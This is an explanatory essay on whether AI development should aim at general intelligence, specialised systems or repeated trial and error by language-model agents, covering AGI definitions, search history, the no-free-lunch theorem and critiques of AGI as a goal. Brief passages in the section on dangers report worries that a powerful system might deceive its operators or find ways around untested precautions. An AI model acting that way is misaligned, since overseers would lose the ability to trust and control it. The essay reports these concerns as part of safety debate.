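# General intelligence or persistent trial and error: what AI development should aim for, and how far attempts can replace ability

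## What the question asks and the terms it needs

Artificial general intelligence (AGI, or simply general intelligence) means the ability to learn and perform well across a very wide range of tasks. Researchers disagree about the exact definition, and some disputes over AGI are only about what the term means. Several of the companies that build the largest AI systems have named AGI as their goal, but the goal is older than the name. In his 2018 essay *Steps Toward Super Intelligence I, How We Got Here*, the roboticist Rodney Brooks recalls that the founders of AI and most researchers after them wanted human-level intelligence, and that a few small groups later adopted the label AGI to set themselves apart from the mainstream. He thought none of these groups knew how to achieve it, and he suspected it would take hundreds of years.

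Other developers build specialised systems, each meant to do well in one domain or on one stated goal. A chess engine, for example, beats every human player but can do nothing else. Language models have since raised a different doubt about whether AI development needs to aim for general intelligence. It costs little to run such a model hundreds of times on the same problem, so a system that reasons rather weakly might reach the same ends if it tries often, checks its results and keeps going.

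People tend to debate what AI developers should aim for and how far repeated attempts can replace ability as if these were one question. The first depends on what people want from AI, what it costs and which risks they will accept. The second is mostly empirical, with some arithmetic.

A bicycle lock shows why an answer to one question does not settle the other. The lock has four dials with ten digits each, so there are 10,000 codes. At five seconds a try, trying them all takes just under fourteen hours, and finding the right one takes about seven on average. In *Without Miracles*, a book on trial and error in nature and thought, Cziko describes a thief doing the same with the code of a stolen bank card, and points out that a failed try rules out only that number. The physicist Richard Feynman (1985), by contrast, recalls in *Safecracker Meets Safecracker*, part of his memoirs, that with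 some new filing cabinets that had combination locks, he first had to understand how the lock worked.

If both methods open the bicycle lock, patience can replace insight on that lock, but this doesn't mean a school for locksmiths should turn out patient people who know nothing about locks. Next year's lock may have ten dials, so that the same person would need almost 1,600 years to try every code, or it may jam after three wrong tries. Suppose instead that patience fails on every lock in town, but one cheap tool made for the local brand opens them all. The school would still have no reason to train all-round engineers. Whether trying is enough depends on the lock, the time available and the consequences of a wrong try. To decide what to teach, the school needs to consider which locks its pupils will meet and what else people with a deep knowledge of locks might do with it.

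Most real problems fall somewhere between Feynman and the thief. If each dial clicks faintly at its correct digit, someone who listens for the clicks can open the lock in at most forty tries. That person is still only trying digits, but has noticed a clue that lets them find each digit separately.

### How a language-model agent works

The debate centres on language-model agents, which already combine trained ability with repeated trying. Developers start by pretraining a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers. They adjust these numbers until the network predicts well which word fragment comes next in a huge body of text. The network learns grammar, facts and many problem-solving routines in the process, because all of them help with the prediction.

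Developers next use reinforcement learning on tasks whose results a program can check, such as mathematics problems with known answers or programming tasks with tests. They collect many attempts from the model, then adjust its numbers to make the kind of output that succeeded more likely. This is also trial and error, but it happens before customers use the model, and the improvement remains in the model.

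Models with this training reason at length before they answer, often starting several approaches and dropping them. In an agent, another program gives the model tools. The model outputs a command, for instance to run a set of tests, and the program executes it and adds the result, including any error messages, to the text that the model works from in the next round. This repeats until the tests pass or the money runs out. So the dispute over persistence is about how much of the work a better model should do and how much can be left to more rounds.

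### The vocabulary of attempts

An invented case can carry most of the terms. A software company has 100 open bugs and an agent that writes patches for them.

*Capability* here means how often a system succeeds at a task in one attempt on a fixed budget. If the agent fixes 20 of the 100 bugs on the first attempt, its capability on this work is 20%. *Persistence* means continuing to make attempts after failure, with or without learning from the failures. The agent may start afresh fifty times on the same bug, or it may use each error message to amend its last patch. Both count as persistence, though they behave very differently, as the clicking lock example suggests. *Search* means generating candidate solutions and using a rule to keep those that score or test well. For example, the agent might write fifty patches, keep the three that pass the most tests, and write variations on those.

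The *checker*, which many papers call a verifier, determines whether an attempt succeeded. Here it is the company's test suite. In mathematics it may be a proof checker, a program that goes through a formal proof line by line, and elsewhere it may be a score or a human judge. *Coverage*, which papers write as pass@k, is the share of tasks on which at least one of k attempts is correct. If fifty attempts per bug produce at least one correct patch for 60 of the 100 bugs, coverage at fifty attempts is 60%, three times the capability. *Selection* means picking the correct attempt out of those made. If the tests are sloppy and the company ships the right patch for only 35 bugs, it has lost 25 of the 60 possible fixes in selection.

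On some of the 40 bugs without a single correct patch, the agent was unlucky, and another few hundred attempts would produce one. Others are *blind spots*, tasks on which the chance of a correct attempt is zero or practically zero, perhaps because the fault lies in a component that the model never connects with the symptom. Fifty failures look the same in both cases, so it is hard to know when to stop.

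The company can also divide its money between two kinds of computation. *Training compute* is the computation used to make a model, and the developer pays for it once. *Test-time compute*, or inference compute, is the computation used to run the model on a task, through longer reasoning or more attempts, and somebody pays for it every time. The *exchange rate* between the two is how much of one it takes to match the effect of more of the other. For example, on a particular set of bugs, fifty runs of one model might fix as many as one run of a model that took ten times as much computation to train. The rate may be quite different on other work.

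An *agent loop* is a program that runs a model repeatedly on the same goal, feeding back the results each time, until a check passes. A simple one might tell the agent every ten minutes which tests still fail. A model's *time horizon* is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%, measured by how long the task would take a skilled human. If a model fixes half of the bugs that would take a good programmer two hours, its 50% time horizon on such work is two hours, even if it needs only four minutes for each bug.

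### The older argument about search

The argument over trying and understanding is about as old as AI. In *Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence*, a 1961 survey of the young field, Minsky observed that anyone who can check a proposed solution can in principle solve the problem by testing every possible answer. In that sense all well-defined problems are trivial, but in practice the method is hopeless for any serious problem. Minsky put the number of move choices in chess at about 10<sup>120</sup>, too many even for a computer made of all the particles in the galaxy. He added that being able to tell which of two attempts is better is not enough, because the searcher also needs a way to find new attempts that resemble the good ones. On many hard problems a small change makes either no difference or a very large one, so a search by small steps yields little information about what to try next.

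Allen Newell and Herbert Simon turned this into a general hypothesis in 1976. To state a problem is to specify a test for solutions and a generator of candidates, and a problem solver works by generating and modifying candidates until one passes the test. On this view all problem solving is search, and intelligence consists in finding the right candidate early and so searching less. Chess programs of the time went through as many as a million branches, whereas grandmasters seldom looked at more than a hundred. They added that the space of candidates must contain some detectable pattern. If solutions are scattered at random, a more intelligent system does no better than a less intelligent one. Intelligence therefore helps at once with a clicking lock, but with a silent one it helps only someone who stops trying codes and studies the mechanism.

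They also concluded that brute force was an unpromising way to achieve good chess, but in 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by searching some 200 million positions a second. Deep Blue's builders had put a great deal of chess knowledge into the way it scored positions, so the search was hardly blind. The match doesn't undermine the definition of intelligence, but it does disprove the assumption that a machine short of intelligence, in this sense, could not reach the top in chess by searching.

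In 1960 the psychologist Donald Campbell described discovery as blind variation and selective retention, in which people produce ideas without knowing which will work and keep the ones that do. *Without Miracles* quotes his claim that such a process is fundamental to "all genuine increases in knowledge". *The trial-and-error method*, an entry on the Principia Cybernetica website, treats this as the same mechanism as Newell and Simon's generating and testing. The outline is the same, but Newell and Simon asked how a generator gets better, while Campbell insisted that at the edge of knowledge nobody can have a generator good enough to make blind trials unnecessary.

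The word "blind" has caused a lot of trouble. In *The Blind-Variation and Selective-Retention Theory of Creativity*, Simonton (2022), the theory's most prolific defender, admits that he had wrongly equated it with "random", which Campbell never required. He now uses three quantities between 0 and 1: the initial probability *p* that an idea comes to mind, its eventual usefulness *u*, and the person's advance knowledge *v* of that usefulness. An idea's sightedness is *puv*, and its creativity is (1 − *p*)*u*(1 − *v*). With *p* = 0.1, *u* = 0.9 and *v* = 0.5, creativity is about 0.41 and sightedness is less than 0.05. Under these formulas, an idea cannot score high on both. The link between creativity and blindness therefore follows from the definitions, and a critic who defines creativity differently need not accept it.

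The more obvious objection is that people who solve problems usually have some idea of what will work. *The Principle of Blind Variation*, also on the Principia Cybernetica website, replies that they gained this knowledge through earlier trial and error and remember what succeeded. The reply fits reinforcement learning rather well, though it is offered as a postulate. Gabora (2013) objects instead that when an artist makes a series of sketches, each sketch changes the criteria for judging the next, so the artist is not selecting among rival candidates. An agent that revises a single patch fifty times differs in the same way from one that makes fifty fresh starts. Cziko accepts Campbell's claim for new knowledge but thinks it goes too far as an account of every process that produces a good fit. His counterexample is again a lock. One can push a blank key into it and file the key according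 to the marks the lock leaves, without guessing.

### Three positions and where they part

Some people think AI development should aim for general intelligence, arguing that a broad ability to learn is what lets a system handle work nobody foresaw. Others think developers should choose particular goals and build specialised systems for them, and that this can provide most of the benefit. A third group favours persistence, arguing that present or even weaker models, given many attempts and a good checker, can do much of the work for which others want general intelligence.

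The positions overlap more than the debate suggests, because persistence is an answer to the question of replacement and the other two are answers to the question of aim. One can believe that a great many attempts will do for most office work and still want AGI for the rest, or believe that attempts achieve little and still prefer specialised systems on grounds of safety. The disagreements that evidence can bear on are these:

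- how fast coverage grows with the number of attempts, and how much of the remaining failure consists of blind spots;
- what the exchange rate is between a stronger model and more attempts with a weaker one, and whether it holds up as tasks get harder;
- how much of the gain from repeated attempts is left when the checker makes mistakes, or when nobody can write one;
- whether AI's mathematical discoveries came from search or from something that deserves the name of understanding;
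- how far trial and error gets a system in an environment that is new to it and comes without instructions;
- whether recent progress came from better models or from more spending on each task.

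## The case for aiming at general intelligence

Many people who want AI developers to aim for general intelligence argue roughly that nobody knows which problems AI will need to solve in the future. The locksmith school could defend training all-round engineers in the same way, because nobody knows which locks the town will have in twenty years. But their definitions of general intelligence vary, and whether a weak but patient system could qualify depends on the definition.

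### What its supporters mean

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, went through a long list of psychologists' definitions and reduced them to one: intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They then wrote this as a formula:

Υ(*π*) = Σ<sub>*μ*</sub> 2<sup>−*K*(*μ*)</sup> × *V*(*π*, *μ*)

*π* is the agent, which chooses the actions, and *μ* is an environment, which returns an observation and a reward after each action. In one of their examples, the environment tosses two coins and the agent guesses the number of heads. An agent that always guesses one head wins half the rounds if the coins are fair, but one that keeps count can do better if they are biased. *V* is the agent's expected total reward in that environment, capped at 1, and the sum runs over every such environment that a computer program can describe. *K*(*μ*) is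 the length in bits of the shortest such program. Each extra bit halves the weight, so an environment that takes 30 bits to describe counts about a thousandth as much as one that takes 20.

The environments are weighted partly because infinitely many of them can't all count equally, and partly because of Occam's razor, the rule of preferring the simplest explanation that fits. After 2, 4, 6, 8 most people expect 10, although a more complicated formula fits the same numbers and gives 58. Agents that expect the simpler pattern score higher on the measure. Chess is only one term in the sum, however well an engine plays it. Legg and Hutter remark that Kasparov would still be a formidable player if the rules of chess changed, whereas Deep Blue would be useless until people reworked it.

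They also noted that, given enough time, trying a vast number of solutions may succeed with hardly any intelligence, so they took intelligence to be adapting and learning as fast as the problem allows. A thief who works through 10,000 codes opens the lock, but he gets little reward in an environment where the reward shrinks with every minute he takes.

Nobody can calculate an agent's score, because no program can compute *K* in general. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, acknowledge that turning the measure into a practical test is not straightforward. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the wide range of environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor in weighting them. Under this weighting, running a hospital would count for almost nothing in the sum, because it takes a very long description.

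*Position: Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), from Google DeepMind, proposes a measure closer to ordinary work. It rates a system on how well it performs and over how wide a range of tasks. "Emerging" means about as good as an unskilled person or somewhat better. "Competent", "expert" and "virtuoso" mean at least as good as 50%, 90% and 99% of adults who have the skill in question, and "superhuman" means better than everyone. Deep Blue is rated a virtuoso at one narrow task, while the ChatGPT of 2023 is rated an "emerging AGI", the lowest of these levels for general systems. A general system must be able to learn new skills, but it doesn't need a body. The paper leaves open which tasks to include and what share of them a system must master.

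*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) gives the third definition: an AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". It scores AI systems on ten broad abilities, each worth 10%, taken from the theory behind most modern intelligence tests. These include reasoning, working memory and visual processing. OpenAI's GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27% and GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57%. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but both models scored zero for storing new long-term memories.

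An average can hide a zero like that one. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) objects that in people an extreme weakness in one area usually impairs the whole, and proposes that a machine's score should reflect this. Multiplying the ten ability scores instead of adding them would give GPT-5 a total of zero. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that the definition also does not state whether an ability counts if a system shows it only when prompted.

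The same system can rank quite differently under these definitions. A machine that had learnt nothing yet but could learn anything quickly would do very well by Legg and Hutter's measure and fail the test for a well-educated adult. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), which Legg and Hutter co-wrote, notes that the theoretical best learner should be compared with a model's design and training procedure rather than with the trained model, which has already done most of its learning. The same paper, however, defines AGI as a system at the median human level on most cognitive tasks.

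These papers also treat persistence differently. Hendrycks and colleagues test for underlying abilities because a system may solve a general task by compensating for an ability it lacks. Morris and colleagues look only at what a system can do, not how it does it. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, also at Google DeepMind, go further in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) and recommend testing the whole system, including its built-in tools. They admit that a model's apparent intelligence then depends on the software around it. By that standard, an agent loop that makes up for weak reasoning is part of the system's intelligence, so the choice between general intelligence and persistence partly disappears.

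### Why one broad learner

People who favour a general system usually begin with transfer, which means using what was learnt in one field in another. *Is “general intelligence” a meaningful concept?*, a page on the companion site to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, compares two newcomers to a town. Alice memorises the routes to her office and the shops, while Beth studies a map. Alice may be quicker on her usual routes, but Beth can drive anywhere, and what she learnt could also help her avoid rush-hour traffic or lay out the streets of another town. Wang (2006), in *Artificial Intelligence*, similarly distinguishes what a system can do from what it can learn to do. He proposes building a general-purpose "child" that becomes a specialist through experience and can still revise its expertise.

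The page's example from AI is AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, because variants of its algorithm went on to master chess and Atari video games. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because DeepMind trained the programs on each game separately, so the method carried over but the skill at Go did not. Language models are closer to Beth, since one trained network can answer questions about law and write code. But it is hard to tell whether the model uses what it learnt in one field in the other or was simply trained on a lot of text about both.

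Another argument for general intelligence would hold even if little transferred between tasks. People cannot list in advance all the tasks that will matter, so they cannot build a specialist for each. Morris and colleagues give this as a reason for treating the ability to learn new skills as essential and for wanting a test to which examiners keep adding tasks. Wang had argued earlier that once someone fixes a set of test problems, an engineer can design a system that does well on them and can do nothing else. He compares such systems to tools, saying that people can make one that beats bare hands at any single job, but that a collection of them does not replace hands.

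The theory behind Legg and Hutter's measure makes this argument precise. Genewein and colleagues explain that a specialised algorithm may beat the theoretical best general learner on a fixed set of benchmarks, but the general learner is bound to overtake it eventually as the set grows broader, provided both have the same training data. However, the set may have to become very broad before this happens, and a business with six known tasks may never reach that point. The ideal learner also needs a computation that no machine can carry out. The argument is strongest where surprises are frequent and nobody has time to build a new specialised algorithm for each one.

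The most practical argument for general models is cost. Bloomberg's financial language model, BloombergGPT, presented in 2023, had about 50 billion adjustable numbers. *FinGPT* (2023) estimates that training it took 650,000 hours of graphics-processor time and cost $2.67 million. At that price, training a separate model for each of a hundred trades would cost $267 million. *FinGPT* adds that such a model can quickly go out of date in a fast-moving market and need costly retraining. General models also go out of date, but retraining one updates it for every trade.

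But a firm that sorts millions of documents a day into the same six categories may save more by running a small specialized model than it spends on building it. Wang himself grants that the most efficient solution is almost always specific to the problem. Falling prices shrink these savings in absolute terms. Genewein and colleagues cite estimates that the price of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen five- to tenfold a year since 2023, or even thirteenfold, so a difference of thousands of dollars today may be negligible in a few years.

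The broadest argument for aiming at general intelligence is what it has already achieved. According to the companion site, a peregrine falcon dives at 240 miles an hour and a sperm whale goes miles below the surface, but humans have flown faster and dived deeper than either in vehicles they designed. Evolution never selected humans for the deep sea. On this account, they reached it through the versatility of their minds, which they inherited from ancestors whose hardest engineering problem was making a spear.

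This is a good argument that versatility is real and enormously useful, but it is less clear that individual minds deserve the credit. Nobody designed a submarine from first principles in one lifetime, and anyone who agrees with Campbell that new knowledge comes from blind trials will credit it to centuries of failed hulls and what the survivors wrote down. The submarine is also a specialised machine. Humans used their general intelligence to build a narrow tool, which is roughly what advocates of specialised AI recommend.

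### What *The Bitter Lesson* praises

People on this side of the debate often cite *The Bitter Lesson*, a short essay by Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning. Sutton (2019) looks back over seventy years of AI and concludes that general methods which exploit growing computing power have proved the most effective in the end, by a large margin. Researchers kept building their own knowledge of a field into their programs. This was satisfying and helped at first, but progress levelled off, and a cruder method with far more computation overtook these programs.

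Sutton's examples span several decades. Massive search beat Kasparov at chess, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to capture how people understand the game. Twenty years later, search also succeeded at Go, combined with learning from games the program played against itself. In a speech-recognition competition in the 1970s, statistical methods beat programs that used knowledge of words and the human vocal tract. In computer vision, networks that learn their own features replaced programs that looked for edges and cylinders. Sutton names search and learning as two methods that seem to keep improving however much computation one adds.

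"General" here describes the method, and a general method can produce a narrow system. Deep Blue is one of Sutton's main examples even though it could not play draughts. A developer could follow his advice fully, train a very large network on nothing but protein data and get a specialist. Since search is one of his two methods, an advocate of persistence can cite the essay at least as fairly as an advocate of AGI can. Near the end, Sutton says he wants agents that can discover as people can, and do not merely contain what people have discovered. This is the closest the essay comes to general intelligence, but the history of chess and speech recognition doesn't establish it.

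Sutton's essay also simplifies the history a little. Deep Blue's search relied on its builders' knowledge of chess, and Sutton himself mentions that modern vision networks have certain assumptions about images built in. The lesson holds as a tendency, but it offers little guidance on how much human knowledge is worth adding to a system that has to work next year.

### General models against specialists

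BloombergGPT was an early test case for this debate. In *Are ChatGPT and GPT-4 General-Purpose Solvers for Financial Text Analytics?*, Li, Chan and colleagues (2023) ran OpenAI's general models on eight sets of financial tasks. They compared the scores with Bloomberg's published results and with those of small models that other researchers had each trained for a single task. The table shows six of the eight sets, with scores out of 100. The last row gives the share of correct answers. The other rows give F1, which combines the share of the right items that a model finds with the share of the items it finds that are right.

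| Task | BloombergGPT | GPT-4 | Small model trained for the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging the mood of financial news | 51 | 86 | 84 |
| Judging the mood towards a particular company or topic | 75 | 88 | 87 |
| Sorting commodity headlines | 82 | 86 | 95 |
| Finding names in financial agreements | 61 | 57 | 83 |
| Identifying how two named entities are related | not tested | 47 | 56 |
| Answering a chain of questions that need calculation | 43 | 76 | 61 |

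GPT-4 beat BloombergGPT on four of the five tasks they shared, by a wide margin where the task called for calculation. It did less well against the small specialist models, and clearly lost to them on headlines, names and relations. These are old models, and present ones would presumably do better, but the comparison still provides evidence for both sides. The specialist that scored 83 at finding names had been trained on agreements much like those in the test. When the researchers trained the same kind of model on non-financial text, it scored 17. A specialist can be excellent on text like its training data and nearly useless on text of a different kind, which is what we should expect if the argument about unlistable tasks is right.

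The table does not show that breadth made GPT-4 better. Li and colleagues suggest that the larger size of OpenAI's models may explain their lead over BloombergGPT, but their own figures complicate this. BloombergGPT beat three older general models on four of the five tasks and practically tied with the best of them on the fifth. One of these, BLOOM, had 176 billion adjustable numbers, more than three times as many as BloombergGPT. So financial training did help against general models of its own generation, including a much bigger one. GPT-4 also had some mixture of scale, better training and later refinement, and the comparison cannot separate the effects of these from the effect of breadth. A fair test would train a broad and a narrow model with the same computation and equally good methods.

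Supporters of general models reasonably reply that breadth makes scale easier to reach. A model that serves lawyers, programmers and schoolchildren attracts far more money than one for bond traders, and there is far more text to train it on. This would explain why generalists tend to win in practice even if breadth itself adds little. But the argument depends on markets, and a government or a rich company could decide to spend as much on a specialist.

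A later comparison comes from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest in which school pupils try to solve six problems for up to 42 points. In July 2024 DeepMind tried two specialised systems on that year's problems: AlphaProof, which searched for proofs in the formal language Lean, and AlphaGeometry 2. People first had to translate the problems into formal language. The systems solved four of the six and scored 28 points, one short of a gold medal, but they needed up to three days for some problems, while the pupils have two sessions of four and a half hours. A year later a version of Google's general language model Gemini read the problems and wrote its proofs in English, within the pupils' time limit, and scored 35 points, enough for gold. OpenAI reported the same score for an experimental language model, and its systems for programming contests also became more general.

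Within a year, a single system had replaced two specialist systems and a team of translators. But Google had prepared Gemini for the event with extra training in mathematical reasoning, a collection of good solutions and some hints on olympiad problems, and the model explored several approaches in parallel. The result supports starting from a general model. It doesn't show that general training was enough, or how much of the score came from trying several approaches.

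By 2026 attention had shifted from contests to research. Genewein and colleagues mention a batch of hundreds of mathematical manuscripts from OpenAI, many with proofs in Lean, the specialised language that people once had to write for AlphaProof. The continued use of Lean fits Wang's picture of a general core that picks up special tools when it needs them.

### Possible, powerful and wise

All of this bears on whether general intelligence is possible and useful, but it could be both and still be a bad goal. Wang's position shows how easy it is to confuse whether something is a good goal with whether it belongs to AI research. He holds that the field should not aim at problem-specific solutions because its purpose is to deal with novel situations. That may be right about the field, but an airline that needs a good timetable has no reason to care whether its software counts as AI.

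The people closest to building general intelligence take its dangers seriously. *Levels of AGI* places most worries about human extinction at the virtuoso and superhuman levels, where a system might deceive its operators while pursuing a badly specified goal. At lower levels, the paper expects the risks to come more from how people use the systems. It also expects some risks to shrink as ability grows, because more capable systems make fewer plain mistakes. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) considers it plausible that powerful AI systems will exist by 2030 and calls for safety measures that developers can put in place at short notice. It plans to use AI to help humans supervise sufficiently powerful systems.

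Yudkowsky and Soares believe general intelligence is real but oppose making it the aim of AI development. On their site, they use the falcon and the whale to argue that it exists, but they concede that nobody has a mature theory of it and wish humanity would understand it better before trying to build it. Otherwise, they expect the outcome stated in their book's title, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They see versatility as a danger, because a machine that could master domains nobody had prepared it for could also find ways around precautions nobody had thought to test. Someone who doubts that AGI is achievable may worry less about the companies' plans than Yudkowsky and Soares do.

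Morris and colleagues treat a system's autonomy as a separate decision from its ability, which allows a compromise. A developer could build an AGI and use it only as a tool or a consultant. This would keep many of the benefits and let people decide what to do with the answers. But it would require every developer who builds an AGI to make the same choice, including those whose competitors have just let their own systems act alone.

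## The case for aiming at specialised systems and specific goals

A developer can choose not to build a very broad system, instead of building one and limiting what it may do. People recommend this for different reasons. Some think general intelligence is a confused idea, which makes it a poor target. Others think researchers do worse work when they pursue it. Still others accept the idea but find specialised systems safer, cheaper or easier to describe exactly. Any of these views could be right even if the rest are wrong. For example, even if everyone agreed on what AGI means, a hospital might still be better off with a program that only reads X-rays.

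### Whether people are general

Yann LeCun, a neural network pioneer and Turing Award winner, has disliked the term AGI for years. In a talk in Paris, transcribed in part in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, he called it a misnomer because human intelligence is itself quite specialised. He and three co-authors have since made the argument at length in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026). They consider two things people may mean by calling human intelligence general. One is that an ordinary educated adult can do a great many things, such as planning, walking and thinking in the abstract. The other is that people can train for any job, from plumbing to advanced mathematics. They object that both ideas take human activities as the standard of generality, so humans are bound to meet it.

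Goldfeder and colleagues use chess as their main example. Many people regard Magnus Carlsen as the greatest player of all time, yet he plays far worse than programs that are not particularly hard to write. They conclude that humans are bad at chess and that Carlsen is just much better than other humans. Evolution made people good at what kept them alive, such as moving about, which is hard for computers.

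The example shows how limited people are, but it doesn't show that they are specialised. A decathlete is still a generalist despite losing to the best hurdler and the best javelin thrower. If general intelligence means doing well across a very wide range of tasks, it doesn't require being the best at any of them.

Goldfeder and colleagues also test existing definitions of AGI for whether the goal is feasible, the definition is consistent and progress can be measured. They judge Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence infeasible, because no finite system can do well in every computable environment. They find the standard used by Hendrycks and colleagues, a well-educated adult, inconsistent because educated adults are not general. OpenAI's definition is outperforming humans at most economically valuable work, and they argue that progress towards it can't be measured because the list of tasks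 to test keeps growing. The objection about consistency is largely about wording, and a definition that said "human-level" instead of "general" would avoid it. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that the word "general" does harm, because people who think humans are general try to imitate humans, which is too modest a goal.

They propose to aim for Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence (SAI) instead. An SAI can learn to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and can also learn useful tasks that humans cannot do, without knowing any of them in advance. They would measure progress by how fast a system acquires new skills, so nobody would have to test it on an endless list of them. They acknowledge that this is close to an older proposal by the AI researcher François Chollet to measure how efficiently a system learns, but they reject his use of the word "general" and his focus on human benchmarks.

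However, speed alone cannot rank systems. Suppose one system learns any new card game in an hour but can learn nothing else, while another takes a week to learn each new job but can learn any trade. The first is faster, so anyone who prefers the second must be counting breadth as well as speed. The definition also includes breadth, since "any task humans can do" covers more than most definitions of AGI require. Goldfeder and colleagues exclude useless tasks but leave open what makes a task useful. Their remaining dispute with supporters of AGI is mainly about whether a single system should have all these skills at once. They are clear that the AI that folds proteins should not be the one that folds the laundry.

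They also recommend particular technology: systems that learn from unlabelled data and build world models, which are internal simulations for predicting the results of actions. The goal doesn't require this technology, as they partly concede when they say that SAI prescribes no architecture. LeCun has a stake in the recommendation, because he left Meta to found a company that builds world models, as Hindustan Times' *Human race years away from artificial general intelligence* reports. One of his arguments against language models is that their errors accumulate. If each word fragment has a 1% chance of being wrong, the chance that 500 in a row are right is 0.99<sup>500</sup>, or less than 1%. But this calculation rules out success after any error, and current models often notice that an approach has failed and try another.

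### What the no-free-lunch theorem proves

Goldfeder and colleagues base their claim about feasibility on the no-free-lunch theorem, which David Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997. According to its version for search, any two methods that never check the same place twice do equally well on average across all possible problems, if each problem counts equally.

An example with three closed boxes shows why. Each box either holds a coin or is empty, which makes eight possible arrangements. Anna opens the boxes from left to right until she finds a coin. Ben starts in the middle, then tries the right, then the left. Anna finds a coin in her first box in four of the eight arrangements, in her second box in two and in her third in one, and in the last arrangement all the boxes are empty. Ben's figures are the same. If all eight arrangements are equally likely, no other order does better,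 because finding one box empty doesn't change the chance that another holds a coin.

Now suppose that whoever fills the boxes always puts coins in exactly two neighbouring ones. Only two arrangements are left, and the middle box holds a coin in both. Ben succeeds on his first try every time, while Anna needs a second try in half the cases. Ben does better because his habit fits these boxes, not because he has become a better searcher.

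In machine learning, then, a method can only do better than others by making assumptions that suit its problems. Goldfeder and colleagues add that a system that spreads a finite amount of energy over infinitely many tasks has practically none left for each. This argument is not part of the theorem, and it assumes that learning one task does little for the next, which is sometimes true. They cite research on negative transfer, where tasks compete for the same parts of a network and training on all of them makes the results worse. They also note that some large models send each input to only some of their parts, which they regard as specialisation inside an apparently general system.

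Stein's paradox, a result in statistics, also provides an argument for learning tasks together. El-Mhamdi, Hoang and Tighanimine (2025) raise it as an objection to their own view in *A case for specialisation in non-human entities*. Suppose someone measures three unrelated quantities once each, with an error variance of 1, and gets 1, 2 and 2. Using each measurement as the estimate gives an expected total squared error of 3. A rule that shrinks all three towards zero, by an amount that depends on all of them, has a lower expected total whatever the true values are. Here it would multiply each measurement by 8/9. This may make one of the estimates worse, but a statistician who cares about the total error should estimate the three together. El-Mhamdi and colleagues answer that the result ignores the computation required and assumes that all the data are safe to learn from.

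The theorem came up in a public quarrel in December 2025. LeCun said on a podcast that general intelligence does not exist and that people only have the illusion of being general. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, Hassabis granted that any finite system has to specialise to some degree in the problems it learns from. But he argued that a general system's architecture could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. In this sense, he called brains and today's large AI models approximate Turing machines, after Alan Turing's idealised computer that can run any program. He also found it amazing that people had invented chess with brains that evolved for hunting and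 gathering.

Goldfeder and colleagues reply that they are not confusing the two kinds of intelligence, because they think humans have neither. They say people can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems because human memory, time and attention are finite.

This is true, but most of what people miss is of no interest to anyone. For example, a rule might give a yes or no for every combination of ten yes-or-no facts about a patient. There are 1,024 combinations and therefore 2<sup>1024</sup> possible rules, a number with 309 digits. Nearly all of these rules are as patternless as a list of coin tosses, and no doctor will ever need one. The theorem counts them all equally, whereas Legg and Hutter's measure gives simple environments far more weight, and definitions that refer to human tasks leave out most of these rules. So the theorem rules out a learner that beats every other on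 every conceivable problem, but not one that does well on most problems people care about.

Hassabis's own argument is too weak, though, because an office computer from the 1980s could also run any program with enough memory and time, and nobody would call it generally intelligent. What matters is how quickly a system learns and how much worse it does on each task because it also learns the others, which are questions for experiments. Hassabis's distinction also doesn't answer a fair point from LeCun, who, according to Hindustan Times, told an audience in India in February 2026 that people think they are general because they can only imagine problems they understand. Some useful problems may well lie outside that range.

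Hassabis and LeCun are closer on the state of the technology than their quarrel suggests. According to Fortune (2026), both said at Davos in January 2026 that large language models were not a path to human-level intelligence, and Hassabis described current systems as nowhere near it. However, The Decoder's *Deepmind's Hassabis sees humanity "in the foothills of the singularity"* reports that by May Hassabis thought AGI was possible within five years, while LeCun suggested that current language models were not intelligent.

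### A goal that harms research

*Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues, 2025) argues that talk of AGI makes it harder for researchers to choose good goals, and describes six traps. This argument doesn't require general intelligence to be impossible or meaningless.

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues call one trap the "illusion of consensus". News stories and company brochures use "AGI" as if its meaning were settled, although researchers disagree about what it means and how to achieve it. Scholars who study privacy or fairness also disagree about what those terms mean, but they discuss it openly, and some find the disagreement useful. A second trap is "supercharging bad science", because a vague goal makes it easy to count almost anything as progress. One group of researchers took a model's ability to connect objects with their wider visual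 context as evidence of imagination. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues object that researchers make such claims without asking whether the ability corresponds to human imagination.

Researchers presume value-neutrality when they present a choice of values as a technical matter. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues give the example of universal intelligence, whose formula looks purely mathematical but depends on someone's choice of which abilities count as intelligence. In a goal lottery, researchers adopt a goal because of luck or money. For example, they chase top scores on popular benchmarks to gain reputation and funding, even though those scores poorly predict how a model will perform in real use.

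Generality debt, as they call it, builds up when developers appeal to a system's flexibility and put off deciding what it is for. Engineers normally test a product under standard operating conditions, but a system that is supposed to work in any environment has no such conditions. The last trap is normalized exclusion, in which the people AI will affect, and experts from other fields, have no say in its goals. As an example, they cite press reports that OpenAI and Microsoft had privately agreed to count AGI as achieved only when OpenAI's systems could generate at least $100 billion in profits. Patients or teachers would be unlikely to choose a threshold based on profit.

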